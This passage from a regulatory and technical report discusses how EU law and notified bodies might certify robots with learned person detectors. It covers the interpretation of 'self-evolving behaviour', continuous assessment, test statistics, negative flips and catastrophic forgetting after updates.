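Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose linking what a robot may do to how far it has moved from the state in which it was certified. They call this distance the delta:

$$\Delta(t) = \inf_{b \in B} \lVert S(t) - b \rVert$$

Here S(t) is the state of the system at time t, and B is the certified region, the set of states the certification covers. The delta is zero inside the region and grows as the system moves away from it. Eide and Holt use the delta to decide when a robot needs re-evaluation, not to limit the re-evaluation to what has changed. A robot that has lost its authorisation altogether needs a full new certification.

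Nobody can measure the delta directly. Each authorisation therefore has to name substitute measurements covering the model, the robot's cognitive abilities, its performance at work and its surroundings. Different results trigger different responses. The examples for the arm are invented:

| Trigger | Example on the arm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of an absolute safety limit | The arm hits somebody | Immediate move to a safe state, with an emergency stop if necessary |
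| Extreme loss of one ability | The detector misses ten people in a morning | Narrower permissions at once and mandatory re-evaluation |
| Large, fast and connected changes in several parts | The detector reacts later while the arm moves faster | Narrower permissions and re-evaluation, then suspension or revocation if the problem persists |
| A gradual rise in the combined risk score | Misses increase slightly over several weeks | More monitoring, more supervision or a smaller range of tasks |
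| Surroundings that differ from the certified ones | The factory installs new lamps | Recertification for the new conditions, or a revised description of where the arm may work |

The last row applies even to a fixed model.

Software may narrow the permissions automatically, but a designated oversight body must approve any expansion. Eide and Holt justify this difference by the harm a wrong expansion could cause. The arm's detector might also appear to improve simply because fewer people walked past. A single bad reading lowers the robot's permissions permanently only after somebody confirms it, because one faulty sensor could otherwise restrict the robot for good. A confirmed failure becomes a compulsory test in the next certification. If the arm overlooked a worker in orange overalls, it would have to pass a test for that failure before getting its permissions back.

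A suspended robot returns to work in stages. It first plans actions that a person must confirm, then works under full supervision, and regains its authorisation after an audit. A robot that loses permission during a task may need to reach a safe position before it stops. A care robot lifting a patient from a bed, for example, should first bring the patient to a supported position, because stopping halfway could cause the injury that the rules are supposed to prevent.

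ARC-2 is a detailed proposal, but Eide and Holt have not tested it on a robot or in a simulation. They give no validated thresholds, and they leave open how to combine the different measurements into a distance and whether the mechanism that withdraws permission needs its own performance level. If the arm depends on that mechanism to slow down when its detector deteriorates, the mechanism is arguably a safety function, and a notified body would have to assess it too.

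*Europe's robotics frontier*, an unsigned post on a European Commission discussion site, proposes a looser version of the idea. A robot's licence would depend on live data from the machine, and manufacturers would first test every update on a certified digital copy of the robot. The post doesn't say who would issue the licence or what results would end it.

### How quickly field data would reveal a worse detector

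Suppose the detector on one arm initially misses 24 people in 50,000 approaches, as in the change plan, and 200 people approach the arm each day. It should miss about three people a month, or about six if on-site learning doubles the rate. If a rule required reassessment after six misses in a month, an unchanged detector would have roughly a 7 percent chance of triggering it in any given month, and the worse detector would fail to trigger it in nearly half of all months.

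A manufacturer with 500 arms running the same detector could combine their data and notice a doubled miss rate almost immediately, because it would expect 96 misses a day instead of 48. It could not combine data this way from arms that learn on site, because each has a different detector. Continuous assessment therefore works worst for on-site learning, which prompted the demand for it, and best for manufacturer updates, which can be tested before release anyway.

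### Workers as a source of evidence

Field data reveals that a machine can miss people only after it has failed to notice a real person. KAN Brief's *Fahrerlose mobile Maschinen* (2025) says that some safety questions about driverless machines must not be left to be discovered in use. Yet according to Mirguet, KAN and five other European safety bodies agreed in 2023 that risks from an AI that continues to learn must be reassessed during operation. The two positions are compatible if the manufacturer does everything it reasonably can before sale and uses field data only to find what it missed.

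A conventional device can make it much safer to collect evidence about a learned detector. If a laser scanner stops the arm whenever the detector misses a person, the miss can be recorded without an accident. But the scanner is then providing the protection, as those who would exclude learned functions recommend. If the manufacturer later removed the scanner because the detector had performed well, it would lose its means of finding misses and could no longer tell whether the detector was still performing well.

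Recording people at work also raises privacy questions. Camera images that an investigator may need to establish why the detector failed could also let an employer check how long someone spent at the bench. Nannini and colleagues warn that logs must be detailed enough to reconstruct decisions without becoming a surveillance system that breaches data protection law. They cite February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority that calls for strict retention periods and technical support for erasure when software agents store personal data. Erasure is difficult for a learning detector because deleting a worker's image does not remove its effect on the model's parameters.

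The arm could store images only when the scanner and detector disagree, and delete them after an investigation. Blurring faces would help too, although a blurred image may not reproduce the original mistake. The forklift story from Ståhl and Romani illustrates that workers also have an interest in keeping some records. Giving safety representatives, but not supervisors who assess performance, access to failure records would address both concerns fairly well.

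### Who would act on the results

Continuous assessment needs somebody with the authority to respond. Becker and colleagues explained, when the Machinery Regulation was still a draft, that a notified body tests the AI component before sale and market surveillance authorities monitor products already on the market. The notified body has no live access to the machines, so it may not learn that a detector has become worse on a particular factory floor unless the manufacturer tells it.

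Conditions in the certificate could partly make up for this. The notified body could require monthly figures on how many people the machine failed to detect, and make the certificate valid only while those figures stay below a limit. Full quality assurance would also let it inspect the manufacturer's monitoring during audits. But manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, and a body that demanded monthly data could lose customers to one that did not. The Commission must reflect the AI Act's monitoring duties in the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. Those duties would not solve the problem by themselves, because they require the provider to collect and analyse the data but do not require the notified body to review it.

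## Which learned systems need outside assessment, and who can assess them

A notified body can attach conditions to a certificate only if the manufacturer has to apply for one. The manufacturer of the robot arm has to apply if the camera detector has "self-evolving behaviour", the phrase in items 5 and 6 of the Machinery Regulation's Part A list. On any reading, the phrase covers a detector that learns on site. The dispute is over whether it also covers a detector that the manufacturer trained and then froze. Most learned systems in use are frozen, so the answer decides whether outside assessment of learned safety functions will be routine or rare.

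### The narrow reading: only systems that still change

On the narrow reading, which is the more natural one, a system has self-evolving behaviour only if it keeps changing after sale. A fixed detector gives the same output for the same image on the day of sale and ten years later, so its behaviour does not evolve.

In April 2025, CEMA, which represents makers of agricultural machinery, described self-evolving behaviour as the part of AI that continues to learn once in service, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). It argued that lawmakers would have written "AI" if they had meant all AI.

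The drafting history gives CEMA some support. Slides by the French mechanical engineering federation FIM quote an earlier version of the list, with entries for safety software "including AI systems" and for machines that incorporate such systems. The final text instead refers to "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", so lawmakers evidently wanted to cover less than all AI. If they had only wanted to leave out AI that does not learn, such as a program that follows rules written by experts, the words "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough. Lawyers usually assume that each phrase in a law has some effect, and "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing if every machine-learning system were self-evolving.

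Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, never expressly decides whether the narrow reading is correct, and either side could cite him. Mahler, a law professor in Oslo, uses "self-learning" for the Regulation's phrase and illustrates it with a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles through experience. His main worry is that such a robot could learn to act outside the limits of its original risk assessment. These passages seem to favour the narrow reading. But his example of a device that needs outside assessment is an emergency stop "using machine learning", and he does not require it to keep learning.

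### The broad reading: any learned safety function

On the broad reading, behaviour is self-evolving if it came from training rather than a programmer's rules, whenever the training took place. Intertek (2025) defends this reading at length, arguing that a fixed neural network can respond to new patterns in ways nobody specified. It therefore includes pre-trained networks, combinations of learned models, and models that learned by trial and error before their developers froze them. Intertek attributes this reading to "expert interpretations" but does not name the experts.

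The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* reaches the same conclusion more cautiously. The institute acknowledges that there is no official definition and offers a working one, which covers software that uses machine learning and operates on generalisations from data, whether it is trained before or during operation. Both organisations sell assessments and would gain customers from the broad reading, which is a reason to check their arguments but not to reject them.

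The best argument that the listing also covers systems that no longer learn after sale comes from recital 54, which justifies the listing by data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. None of these characteristics requires a system to change after sale. A fixed detector, for example, depends on its training data and is opaque in the same way as one that still learns.

The 2021 proposal, which Taylor Wessing (2022) reproduced in a marked-up version of the Regulation, lists the difficulty of assessing machine learning before sale and the effects of later software updates as separate concerns. This also suggests that the law's purpose in covering machine learning was not only to address later changes.

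Several parties have used the terms loosely. Four manufacturers' associations asked for a delay partly because of what their *Joint industry position* calls the "notion of AI system mentioned in" items 5 and 6, although neither item mentions AI. IBF Solutions presents the Annex III passage on an "intended evolution" as the Regulation's definition of AI, but that passage only tells manufacturers which hazards to include in the risk assessment.

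### The Commission's test of predictability

CEMA objected that a broad reading would send even the most basic deterministic AI to an outside assessor, but it accepted that the law should cover systems that use machine learning and make unpredictable decisions. In its April 2025 reply, which followed neither reading exactly, the European Commission agreed that what matters is whether a machine's action or reaction is predictable. If it is not, the function counts as an AI-powered safety feature.

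A fixed detector is predictable in that it gives the same answer whenever it is run on the same image, but nobody can tell in advance whether it will register a worker in an unfamiliar posture. This second kind of predictability is the one that matters for safety, because workers do not appear in the same postures and light as in the test images. If CEMA meant this kind too, it conceded much more than its own definition allows.

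The table applies the three tests to the arm's detector and to the machine-learned decision tree that Mattiuzzo and colleagues were willing to accept in a die-casting plant.

| System performing a safety function | Still changes after sale | Came from machine learning | Unpredictable for new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed decision tree with readable rules | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Fixed detector | No | Yes | Yes |
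| Detector with manufacturer updates | Disputable | Yes | Yes |
| Detector that learns on site | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" means that the system would need a notified body under that test. The narrow reading is hardest to apply to manufacturer updates, because the arm's learned behaviour keeps changing even though the arm does not change itself. A manufacturer could collect images from every arm overnight, retrain the detector centrally and install the result automatically each morning. The arms would change as often as if they learned on site, but the manufacturer could argue that none was self-evolving.

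The narrow reading would also require outside assessment only for the detectors that assessors find hardest to assess. DGUV Test considered it impossible to certify systems that keep learning, but was prepared to test fixed ones. CEMA could reply that refusing certification is useful because it keeps a dangerous machine off the market. But if section 1.2.1 already forbids most on-site learning in safety functions, the narrow reading leaves very little for items 5 and 6 to cover.

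The broad reading seems stronger for an opaque model such as the arm's detector, because it fits the recital and the purpose of the listing. It is weaker for the readable decision tree, where the Commission's test gives a more sensible answer. The argument from the wording is still good, though, and a court could accept it.

A manufacturer that has to decide before January 2027 risks more by assessing the detector itself than by paying for an outside examination. If the examination turns out to be unnecessary, the manufacturer loses the fee and some months. But if it assesses the detector itself and a court later adopts the broad reading, every arm it has sold will have gone through the wrong procedure.

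The same phrase appears in Annex III. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer of the arm with a fixed detector would not have to keep data on the detector's decisions for a year, but the requirements for all control systems would still apply.

### The unfinished guide

The Commission's official guide to the Regulation could reduce the uncertainty. An editorial group began work on it in January 2025, with a subgroup for AI-based safety functions. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide variety of positions" on that subject. The subgroup's leader therefore wrote a base draft for the experts to comment on, and planned further meetings in June and July.

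Those meetings did not produce an agreed text. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the first four draft chapters came out on 19 October 2026, and the Commission's expert group endorsed them on 5 November. They cover protection against corruption, seats and restraints, vibration, and contact with overhead power lines. The chapter on corruption is of some use for the arm, because software needs protection whether or not it is self-evolving. The editorial group reported in October that it had not yet fully approved the draft on AI-based safety functions.

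The Commission does not appear to have published a chapter on these functions by early December, about six weeks before the Regulation applies. Its remark about predictability is therefore the closest thing to an official position. EGMF, the garden equipment makers' association, asked for the interpretation in writing, and the Commission promised to put it in the minutes. The minutes are dated 7 November 2025, almost seven months after the meeting.

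The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI include an example very close to the arm, a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. The guidelines classify this system as a safety component without addressing whether it still learns. But they interpret the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which is independent of the Machinery Regulation, so they do not show that such a system is self-evolving.

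In France, industry and public bodies wrote their own guide while they waited, UNM's *Guide pratique sur la notion d’IA* (2025). The group that wrote it included Schneider Electric, Michelin, the labour ministry and the testing institute Ineris. The guide is meant to help readers understand self-evolving systems and their limits, and the group expected it might need revising as the technology changed.

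The Commission told CEMA that even the finished guide can only offer examples and good practice, because binding interpretation is up to the Court of Justice. Until a case reaches the Court, market surveillance authorities in two member states could treat the same arm differently.

### What the notified bodies have agreed

Notified bodies coordinate their practice by publishing agreed answers to common questions, known as recommendations for use. Two of the recommendations in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) concern items 5 and 6, but neither defines self-evolving behaviour. The notified bodies' horizontal committee approved both in June 2025, and the Commission's expert group endorsed them that November.

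Recommendation 00.513 confirms that the notified body assesses only the embedded learned system, not the complete machine. The body may therefore rely on figures it has not checked. Suppose the manufacturer measured the arm's stopping time as 0.3 seconds with an empty gripper, but the arm needs 0.4 seconds when it carries a casting. The formula for the protective separation distance would then require the arm to begin braking 21 centimetres earlier. The notified body could examine the detector thoroughly, find no fault and still certify it for too short a distance.

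Recommendation 00.514 allows a notified body for machinery to check high-risk systems against the AI Act's technical requirements without a full designation under that Act. To qualify, the body must meet four paragraphs of the Act's Article 31, which require independence from the developer, professional integrity and enough staff with knowledge of AI systems and data.

This second recommendation has lost most of its legal basis. Its wording comes from Article 43(3) of the AI Act, and since the July 2026 amendment neither that article nor Article 31 covers machinery. The notified bodies' collection dates from May 2026, and the bodies do not appear to have revised 00.514 since.

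The answer is still correct that a notified body for machinery needs no designation under the AI Act. The loss of Article 31 matters more, because the Machinery Regulation requires notified bodies to have suitable technical knowledge but does not specify expertise in AI and data. Article 31 is also not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over by August 2028. From then on, a notified body may have to judge the quality of training data under Annex III without having to meet the staffing rule written for that task. National authorities can still ask for this expertise when they designate a body, and notified bodies could follow the four paragraphs voluntarily.

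### Who is designated, and for what

A body can become qualified even though harmonised standards are lacking. According to the ETUC, accreditation without standards involves reviewing the body's procedures against the technical state of the art, checking that its staff are competent and carrying out demonstrations on test models. The body also gathers information from manufacturers that use AI. This is a reasonable start, but two bodies could pass such a review with quite different methods for testing a detector.

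The Danish Technological Institute calls itself "one of the few organisations in Europe" approved to examine safety functions with self-evolving behaviour. Danish authorities have designated its certification body, Dancert. The institute's example of a suitable product is a camera that detects people around robots, so a robot arm manufacturer would be a typical customer. It is unclear how many other bodies are designated for items 5 and 6.

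The institute also offers to advise manufacturers on designing their AI and to act as a "technical sparring partner" during development. Where there are few experts, the same organisation may easily help design a detector and then examine it. EU law bars notified bodies from consultancy that could compromise their independence, so the institute has to keep the two services apart. A manufacturer should ask how it does so before buying both.

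No certificate for a learned safety function under items 5 or 6 appears to be public as of early December 2026. This may simply be because the Regulation does not yet apply, although notified bodies can already issue certificates for use from January 2027, or because there are few applicants. In April 2025 the representative of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC told the expert group that AI-based safety systems did not seem to be in use in many machines.

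The first manufacturers and their assessors have no published precedent for how many people a detector may miss. One notified body might accept 24 misses in 50,000 approaches while another allows only a tenth as many. Evaluation reports generally stay confidential, so other manufacturers may not learn which figure an assessor accepted.

### What accident data can show

The Regulation has a procedure for correcting the list if a category proves more or less dangerous than lawmakers thought. Member states had to send the Commission data on accidents and defects by 20 July 2025, and must do so again every five years. The Commission then has a year to analyse the data and propose changes to Annex I.

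The first round of national data is late. Nine member states had not sent their data four months after the deadline, according to CECE's *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting*. In April 2026 the research institute CSIL, which analyses the data for the European Commission, described inconsistent national figures, limited detail and different reporting methods. The report was promised for the next meeting, according to the draft minutes of the Commission's April meeting. As of early December, more than four months after the analysis was due, it does not appear to be public.

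The report is unlikely to resolve any questions about learned safety functions. Under the European Commission's *Guidance to the Member States for the collection of the data* (2024), the first submissions cover accidents from 2019 to 2023. The second round, in 2030, will cover 2024 to 2028, so it will include less than two years of data on machines sold under the new Regulation.

Accident records are also poorly suited to the question. The European workplace accident database classifies accidents by broad type of machine or object. An official can record that a robot struck someone without knowing whether a laser scanner or a learned detector should have stopped it. To report the accident under item 6, somebody would have to find out what kind of software the robot used and whether its design was at fault. The Commission also wanted to include accidents outside work, but the European injury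 database had an incompatible structure. Accidents with service robots in homes are therefore probably missing.

The template has a field for serious close calls, which could include the forklift incident in Ståhl and Romani's story, where the driver braked in time and nobody was hurt. But the authorities can report such a case only if the driver or employer tells them about it, and an employer has little reason to report a close call.

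None of the published accounts of this exercise mentions an accident in which a learned safety function failed. This proves little, because a reported zero can mean missing data, and the guidance requires a member state that enters one to state whether it had no cases or no data. Even a genuine zero means little without a count of the machines in use. Suppose 200 robot arms with learned detectors have each run for three years, and the true rate is one serious accident per thousand arms per year. The expected number of accidents is 0.6, and the chance of having none is 55 percent. If the rate were ten times lower, the chance of none would be 94 percent. A record without accidents would therefore do little to distinguish a fairly dangerous detector from a much safer one.

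At the April 2026 meeting, stakeholders argued that the Commission should balance any additions to Annex I by reviewing existing categories for possible removal. Manufacturers may cite a lack of accidents as a reason to remove items 5 and 6. That would be a weak reason, because lawmakers listed these items for risks that are hard to assess, and missing data do not make the risks easier to assess.

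## Can testing show that a learned safety function is reliable, and does the result survive an update?

Accident records will show little about learned detectors for years, so a notified body has to rely mainly on tests. It needs to know how many tests are enough, and whether the results still count after the manufacturer retrains the detector.

### Parts that break and models that learn

Engineers estimate how reliable a safety circuit is by adding up the failure rates of its parts, rather than by testing it for as long as it is supposed to last. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency stop in which the controller has 2 dangerous failures per billion hours, its input module 1 and its output module 2. The detection part, built around the stop button, adds about 0.9. The total is about 5.9 per billion hours, or one dangerous failure in roughly 19,000 years, which is far longer than anyone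 has observed a controller.

A mistake in ordinary software causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, whereas hardware parts can break at random. IEC 61508, the basic standard on functional safety, therefore prescribes how developers specify, write, review and test software, rather than setting a numerical failure rate for it.

A learned detector fits neither method well. Its mistakes are repeatable, like those of ordinary software, but a reviewer cannot find them in the code because they come from the training data. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) call it a paradox that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification, for example of what a person looks like, since testers then have nothing exact to test against. The training data take the place of the specification.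 If they include few crouching workers, the detector may miss people who crouch, even if its code has no errors.

Assessors can still treat the detector's mistakes as random in one respect, because they do not know who will approach the robot arm next or in what clothes. They can count each approach as a trial and estimate the share of people the detector misses.

### Three million hours without a failure

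Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, the test must be long enough that a machine exactly at the limit would pass only one time in twenty:

$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad T \ge \frac{3.0}{\lambda}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a safety function fails no more than once in a million hours, the loosest limit for performance level d, takes 3 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 342 years of one machine running continuously. A single failure during the test raises the required time to 4.7 million hours.

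The detector only has work to do when somebody approaches, so it makes more sense to count approaches. If the detector misses a share p of people, the number of approaches needed without a miss is:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

*Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) gives the same formula for software that inspects medical devices for defects. Manufacturers typically want 95 percent confidence that a high-risk inspection is right at least 99 percent of the time, and demonstrating this takes 299 trials without an error.

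The arm's detector would have to catch far more than 99 percent of approaches. If 200 people approach each day and the arm runs around the clock, one miss in a million hours is one miss in about 8.3 million approaches.

| Weak end of performance level | Hours needed without a failure | One arm | 500 arms | Approaches needed without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 million | 114 years | 83 days | 8.3 million |
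| d | 3 million | 342 years | 250 days | 25 million |
| e | 30 million | 3,420 years | 6.8 years | 250 million |

The invented change plan for the arm used 50,000 recorded approaches. Even with no misses, they would show only that the detector misses fewer than one person in 16,700, a rate 500 times the limit for level d. With 24 misses, the estimated rate is one miss every ten days. The plan's 200 approaches by a test dummy could rule out only failure rates above about one in 67.

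A test this strict can also reject a good detector. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for estimating a failure probability from randomly chosen cases when some failures occur. By that formula, it would take about 64 million approaches to show that a detector twice as good as required meets the limit for level d.

The performance level counts failures of the safety function even when no one is hurt, and no standard yet gives a different figure for a learned detector's mistakes. A manufacturer could still fairly object that level d was designed for hardware, and that a missed person is not always in the arm's path.

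The arithmetic also assumes that each trial has the same probability of failure and that the trials are independent. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states both assumptions for the standard model of failures per demand. Fifty images of one worker tying a shoelace are not independent, so they don't count as fifty trials. If the factory installs new lamps, the probability of failure may change, and approaches recorded under the old lamps may no longer count.

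### How often learned detectors miss people

Kurzidem and colleagues built a person detection system with three ceiling cameras for a robot arm in a laboratory at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. The learned detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 labelled people in their 2,520 test images, or 25 percent. They deliberately included difficult cases, such as people who were partly hidden or fully covered, so the figure does not estimate how often the detector would miss people on an ordinary day.

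They then calculated that the detector could meet the limit for level b, ten dangerous failures per million hours, by combining nine consecutive images. If each image has a 25 percent chance of a miss, the chance of nine misses in a row is about 4 in a million. Kurzidem and colleagues point out that this holds only if the images are independent. Consecutive images of somebody who stays bent over a shoelace are not independent, and this was one of the cases their detector had trouble with.

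The calculation also wrongly compares a probability per decision with a limit per hour. At thirty images a second, a person in view for an hour appears in 12,000 groups of nine images. Even if all the images were independent, the expected number of complete misses would be about 0.05 an hour, nearly 5,000 times the limit. Waiting for eight more images would also take 0.27 seconds, which adds about 70 centimetres to the example arm's protective separation distance.

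Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif (2025) reported better results from *KoARob*, a project in which a robot lifted returned parcels onto a table for a worker to inspect. Five stereo cameras filmed the worker, and three differently designed learned detectors estimated the positions of the worker's joints. On 1,100 labelled images of ten people, the individual detectors found between 99.3 and 100 percent of people. No single detector located every joint to within half a metre, but the combination did. One way of combining them would have stopped the robot in 21 percent of the images because the detectors disagreed.

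Bermuth and colleagues describe this as 100 percent reliability over a short time. The labelled images came in bursts at ten per second, so many were nearly identical. If the main risk is an unusual build or unusual clothing, the test is closer to ten trials than to 1,100. At 95 percent confidence, ten successes in a row do not rule out a system that fails for one person in four. The researchers want evidence of reliability for at least three years before certification. By the formula above, showing that failures are on average three years apart would take about nine years without a failure.

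Older systems in the review did worse. One from 2019 missed at least 4 percent of people, and one from 2022 missed 8.5 percent of those in its danger zone.

A detector can also lose much of its accuracy when its surroundings change. In *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR*, Jayawickrama, Toikka and Ojala (2026) hung a laser sensor from an indoor crane and tested detectors trained on driving data. Within five metres, the two that worked at all found 43 and 52 percent of people. After retraining on 29 scans from above, the best detector found 85 percent within five metres, and another found 97 percent within one metre. The test set had only 76 scans, but the effect of the new viewpoint is too large to be due to chance.

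Posture also affects detection. For *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), who build robots for construction sites, rendered the same 200 virtual scenes with workers in different poses. Their detector found 54.6 percent of the workers when they stood upright, and about 17 percentage points fewer when they knelt, bent or held other poses taken from real site images. Workers appeared smaller in the image in these poses, but that explained only part of the gap. The difference between postures is more informative than the low overall rate, because the researchers had adapted a general-purpose detector using just 200 construction photographs and no simulated images.

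They also found a reason such people may be missing from the data. Their software discarded training examples in which it could not estimate the body's joints reliably, and four separate checks suggested that it discarded kneeling and bending workers more often than others. A manufacturer that cleaned its test recordings the same way would remove the cases its detector is most likely to miss, which would lower the measured miss rate.

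There is less evidence on light and clothing. *A Confidence-Aware Multimodal Fusion Framework for Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested a recognition system for people working with robots, though not strictly a person detector. Its accuracy fell by 4 percent in low light and fell to 43 percent when something hid the upper body. The researchers simulated low light by darkening the images, which does not reproduce the blur and noise of a real camera in a dim hall. Kurzidem and colleagues list protective suits and uniforms among the appearances that can make a detector fail, but give no separate miss rate for them.

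These were all research prototypes. Commercial detectors may be much better, but manufacturers do not appear to have published comparable tests of them.

### Ways to need fewer tests

Prior evidence can shorten a test. In a Bayesian calculation, the assessor starts with a belief about the detector's miss rate and updates it after each trial. An assessor who starts by treating every rate as equally likely needs about 19,000 approaches without a miss to be 95 percent sure that the detector will register the next 1,000 people. If tests of a closely related detector justify a more favourable starting belief, the assessor needs fewer new approaches, though how much credit those earlier tests deserve is a matter of judgment.

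When a test reveals a miss, the developer may want to fix the fault and restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright, who showed that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. On that assumption, one miss raises the number of approaches needed from 19,000 to about 38,500.

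Simulation could supply 25 million approaches without anyone walking near a robot arm, but its results depend too much on the choice of virtual people to confirm a rate of one miss in 8.3 million. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the standing virtual people with different standing ones and changed nothing else, the share detected rose by about 17 percentage points. Simulation is still a good way to find postures that the system detects poorly, because the developer can change one thing at a time.

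A second learned detector adds much less protection if it tends to miss the same people as the first. Suppose each detector misses 24 people in 50,000. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same person once in 4.3 million approaches, about twice the limit for level d. If the second also misses one in twenty of the people the first misses, this happens about once in 42,000 approaches, or 200 times the limit. The 50,000 recordings are too few to show which is true. Even if the second detector registered all 24 people the first had missed, it could still miss up to 12 percent of the people the first misses in the long run. In the parcel experiment, all three detectors used the same cameras, and the location errors were largest for the ankles, which were often hidden from view.

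A conventional sensor helps more, because engineers can calculate its hardware failure rate and check the sensor with a standard test object. Kurzidem's team added ordinary motion detection to detect people the learned model misses, though it may miss someone who keeps still. On the example arm, a laser scanner near the floor might detect everyone except the two people a day who lean across the bench from the side, so the camera would have to protect only those two. Level d would then require 250,000 approaches of that kind without a miss, instead of 25 million of all kinds, which is still a lot of testing but no longer unrealistic.

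### Better on average, worse for somebody

In the change plan, the retrained detector missed 22 people instead of 24 but did worse on people who were kneeling. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The totals alone are not enough to count the negative flips, because the 22 people might all be among the original 24, or they might all be people the old version detected.

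*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) compares two hypothetical updates to the same model. Both change its overall accuracy by the same amount, but one introduces new errors in one case out of ten and the other in three out of ten. The example concerns harmful phone software, but the arithmetic applies to any detector, because the change in accuracy after an update equals the share of cases it corrects minus the share it newly gets wrong.

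Negative flips can occur even where the model was confidently correct. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), which concerns image classification, explains that adding new categories can shrink the margin by which a model prefers the right answer, so that a slight shift then produces a wrong one. If the manufacturer taught the arm's detector to recognise trolleys, for example, the detector might begin to mistake some people for trolleys. The paper proposes preserving the old margins, but the model may then learn the new categories less well.

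Developers can also train the new model to imitate the old one, or combine several models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that starts by requiring the rate of negative flips to be zero or below a fixed limit, then relaxes this requirement into a training objective that a computer can optimise. The resulting model tends to avoid new errors but is not guaranteed to do so.

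None of these works measured negative flips in a person detector beside a machine, but they give a good reason to compare two versions recording by recording. A fall from 24 misses to 22 could easily be luck. If new errors and corrections were equally likely, five new misses and no corrections among kneeling people would happen by chance only about once in 32 times.

### Robots that forget earlier tasks

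Further training can do much more damage than a few flips. It can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Researchers have described this problem since at least 1989, and recent experiments found it in the vision-language-action models that control robots.

In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a simulated robot that had learned ten tasks received further training on new ones. It then succeeded at the new tasks 93 percent of the time, but its success rate on the earlier tasks fell from 90.8 to 16.6 percent, and to zero on six of them. Testing only the new tasks would not have revealed this loss.

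*Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) trained a controller on ten tasks one after another. Without protection against forgetting, its success rate on each task fell by an average of 76.8 percentage points from its earlier peak. That average includes the last task, which the controller had no chance to forget, and the average loss for the other nine was about 85 points.

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing old training data with the new. In *RECALL* (2026), a controller trained only on newly collected data succeeded in 56.4 percent of attempts at tasks it was meant to retain, compared with 95.6 percent with replay. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that large pretrained controllers forget less, and that replay sometimes improves their performance on earlier tasks. *RL's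 Razor* (2025) found less forgetting when models learned by trial and error than when they imitated examples, though only one of its four tests involved a robot, and that robot was simulated.

This more hopeful evidence has limits. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found that models forgot severely when trained on a sequence of real demonstrations without special precautions. It also argues that some reported success depended on information a robot in use would not have. Replay does not always prevent forgetting. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), robot training cut a model's score on a visual test from 88.87 to 0.04 percent, and mixing in an equal amount of general image data did not prevent the decline. The test asks yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, so a score near zero probably means the model had stopped answering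 in the expected form, not that it could no longer recognise anything.

These experiments concern controllers, and a detector whose single task stays the same may forget less. The risk of forgetting is greatest when a machine learns on site. An arm that trains its detector each night on that day's images, mostly of empty floor, resembles the setting where *RECALL* found the worst losses. The manufacturer could store older images on the arm for replay, and should probably be required to. A manufacturer that retrains centrally has the original data, but the new version may still need testing on every posture.

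### What to test again after an update

Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe a strict rule for inspection software in medical device factories. The manufacturer must comprehensively revalidate a model after retraining it. For the arm, some of the evidence can remain valid if only the detector has changed.

| Evidence | After the manufacturer retrains the detector |
|---|---|
| Braking distance | Still valid if the speed, load and brakes are unchanged |
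| Failure rates of the camera and processor | Still valid if the hardware is unchanged |
| Reaction time | Measure again, even if the new model is the same size |
| Detection results on stored recordings | Repeat for every posture, load and type of lighting |
| Trials with a complete arm | Repeat, because other programs use the detector's output |
| Hours in use without a miss | Not valid as a test of the new version, but may count as prior evidence |

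The recordings can be reused, but they gradually lose their value as a test. Suppose the developers train twenty versions that would each miss 24 people on average, and keep the one with the best result. By luck alone, that version will probably miss only about 15, though it is no better than the others. The manufacturer therefore needs some fresh recordings for the final test, kept away from the people who choose between versions.

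A change in the surroundings requires a different selection of tests. If the factory replaces its lamps but leaves the detector unchanged, the reaction time and braking distance still hold, but the detection results need to be checked under the new light.

### What the evidence means for the four views

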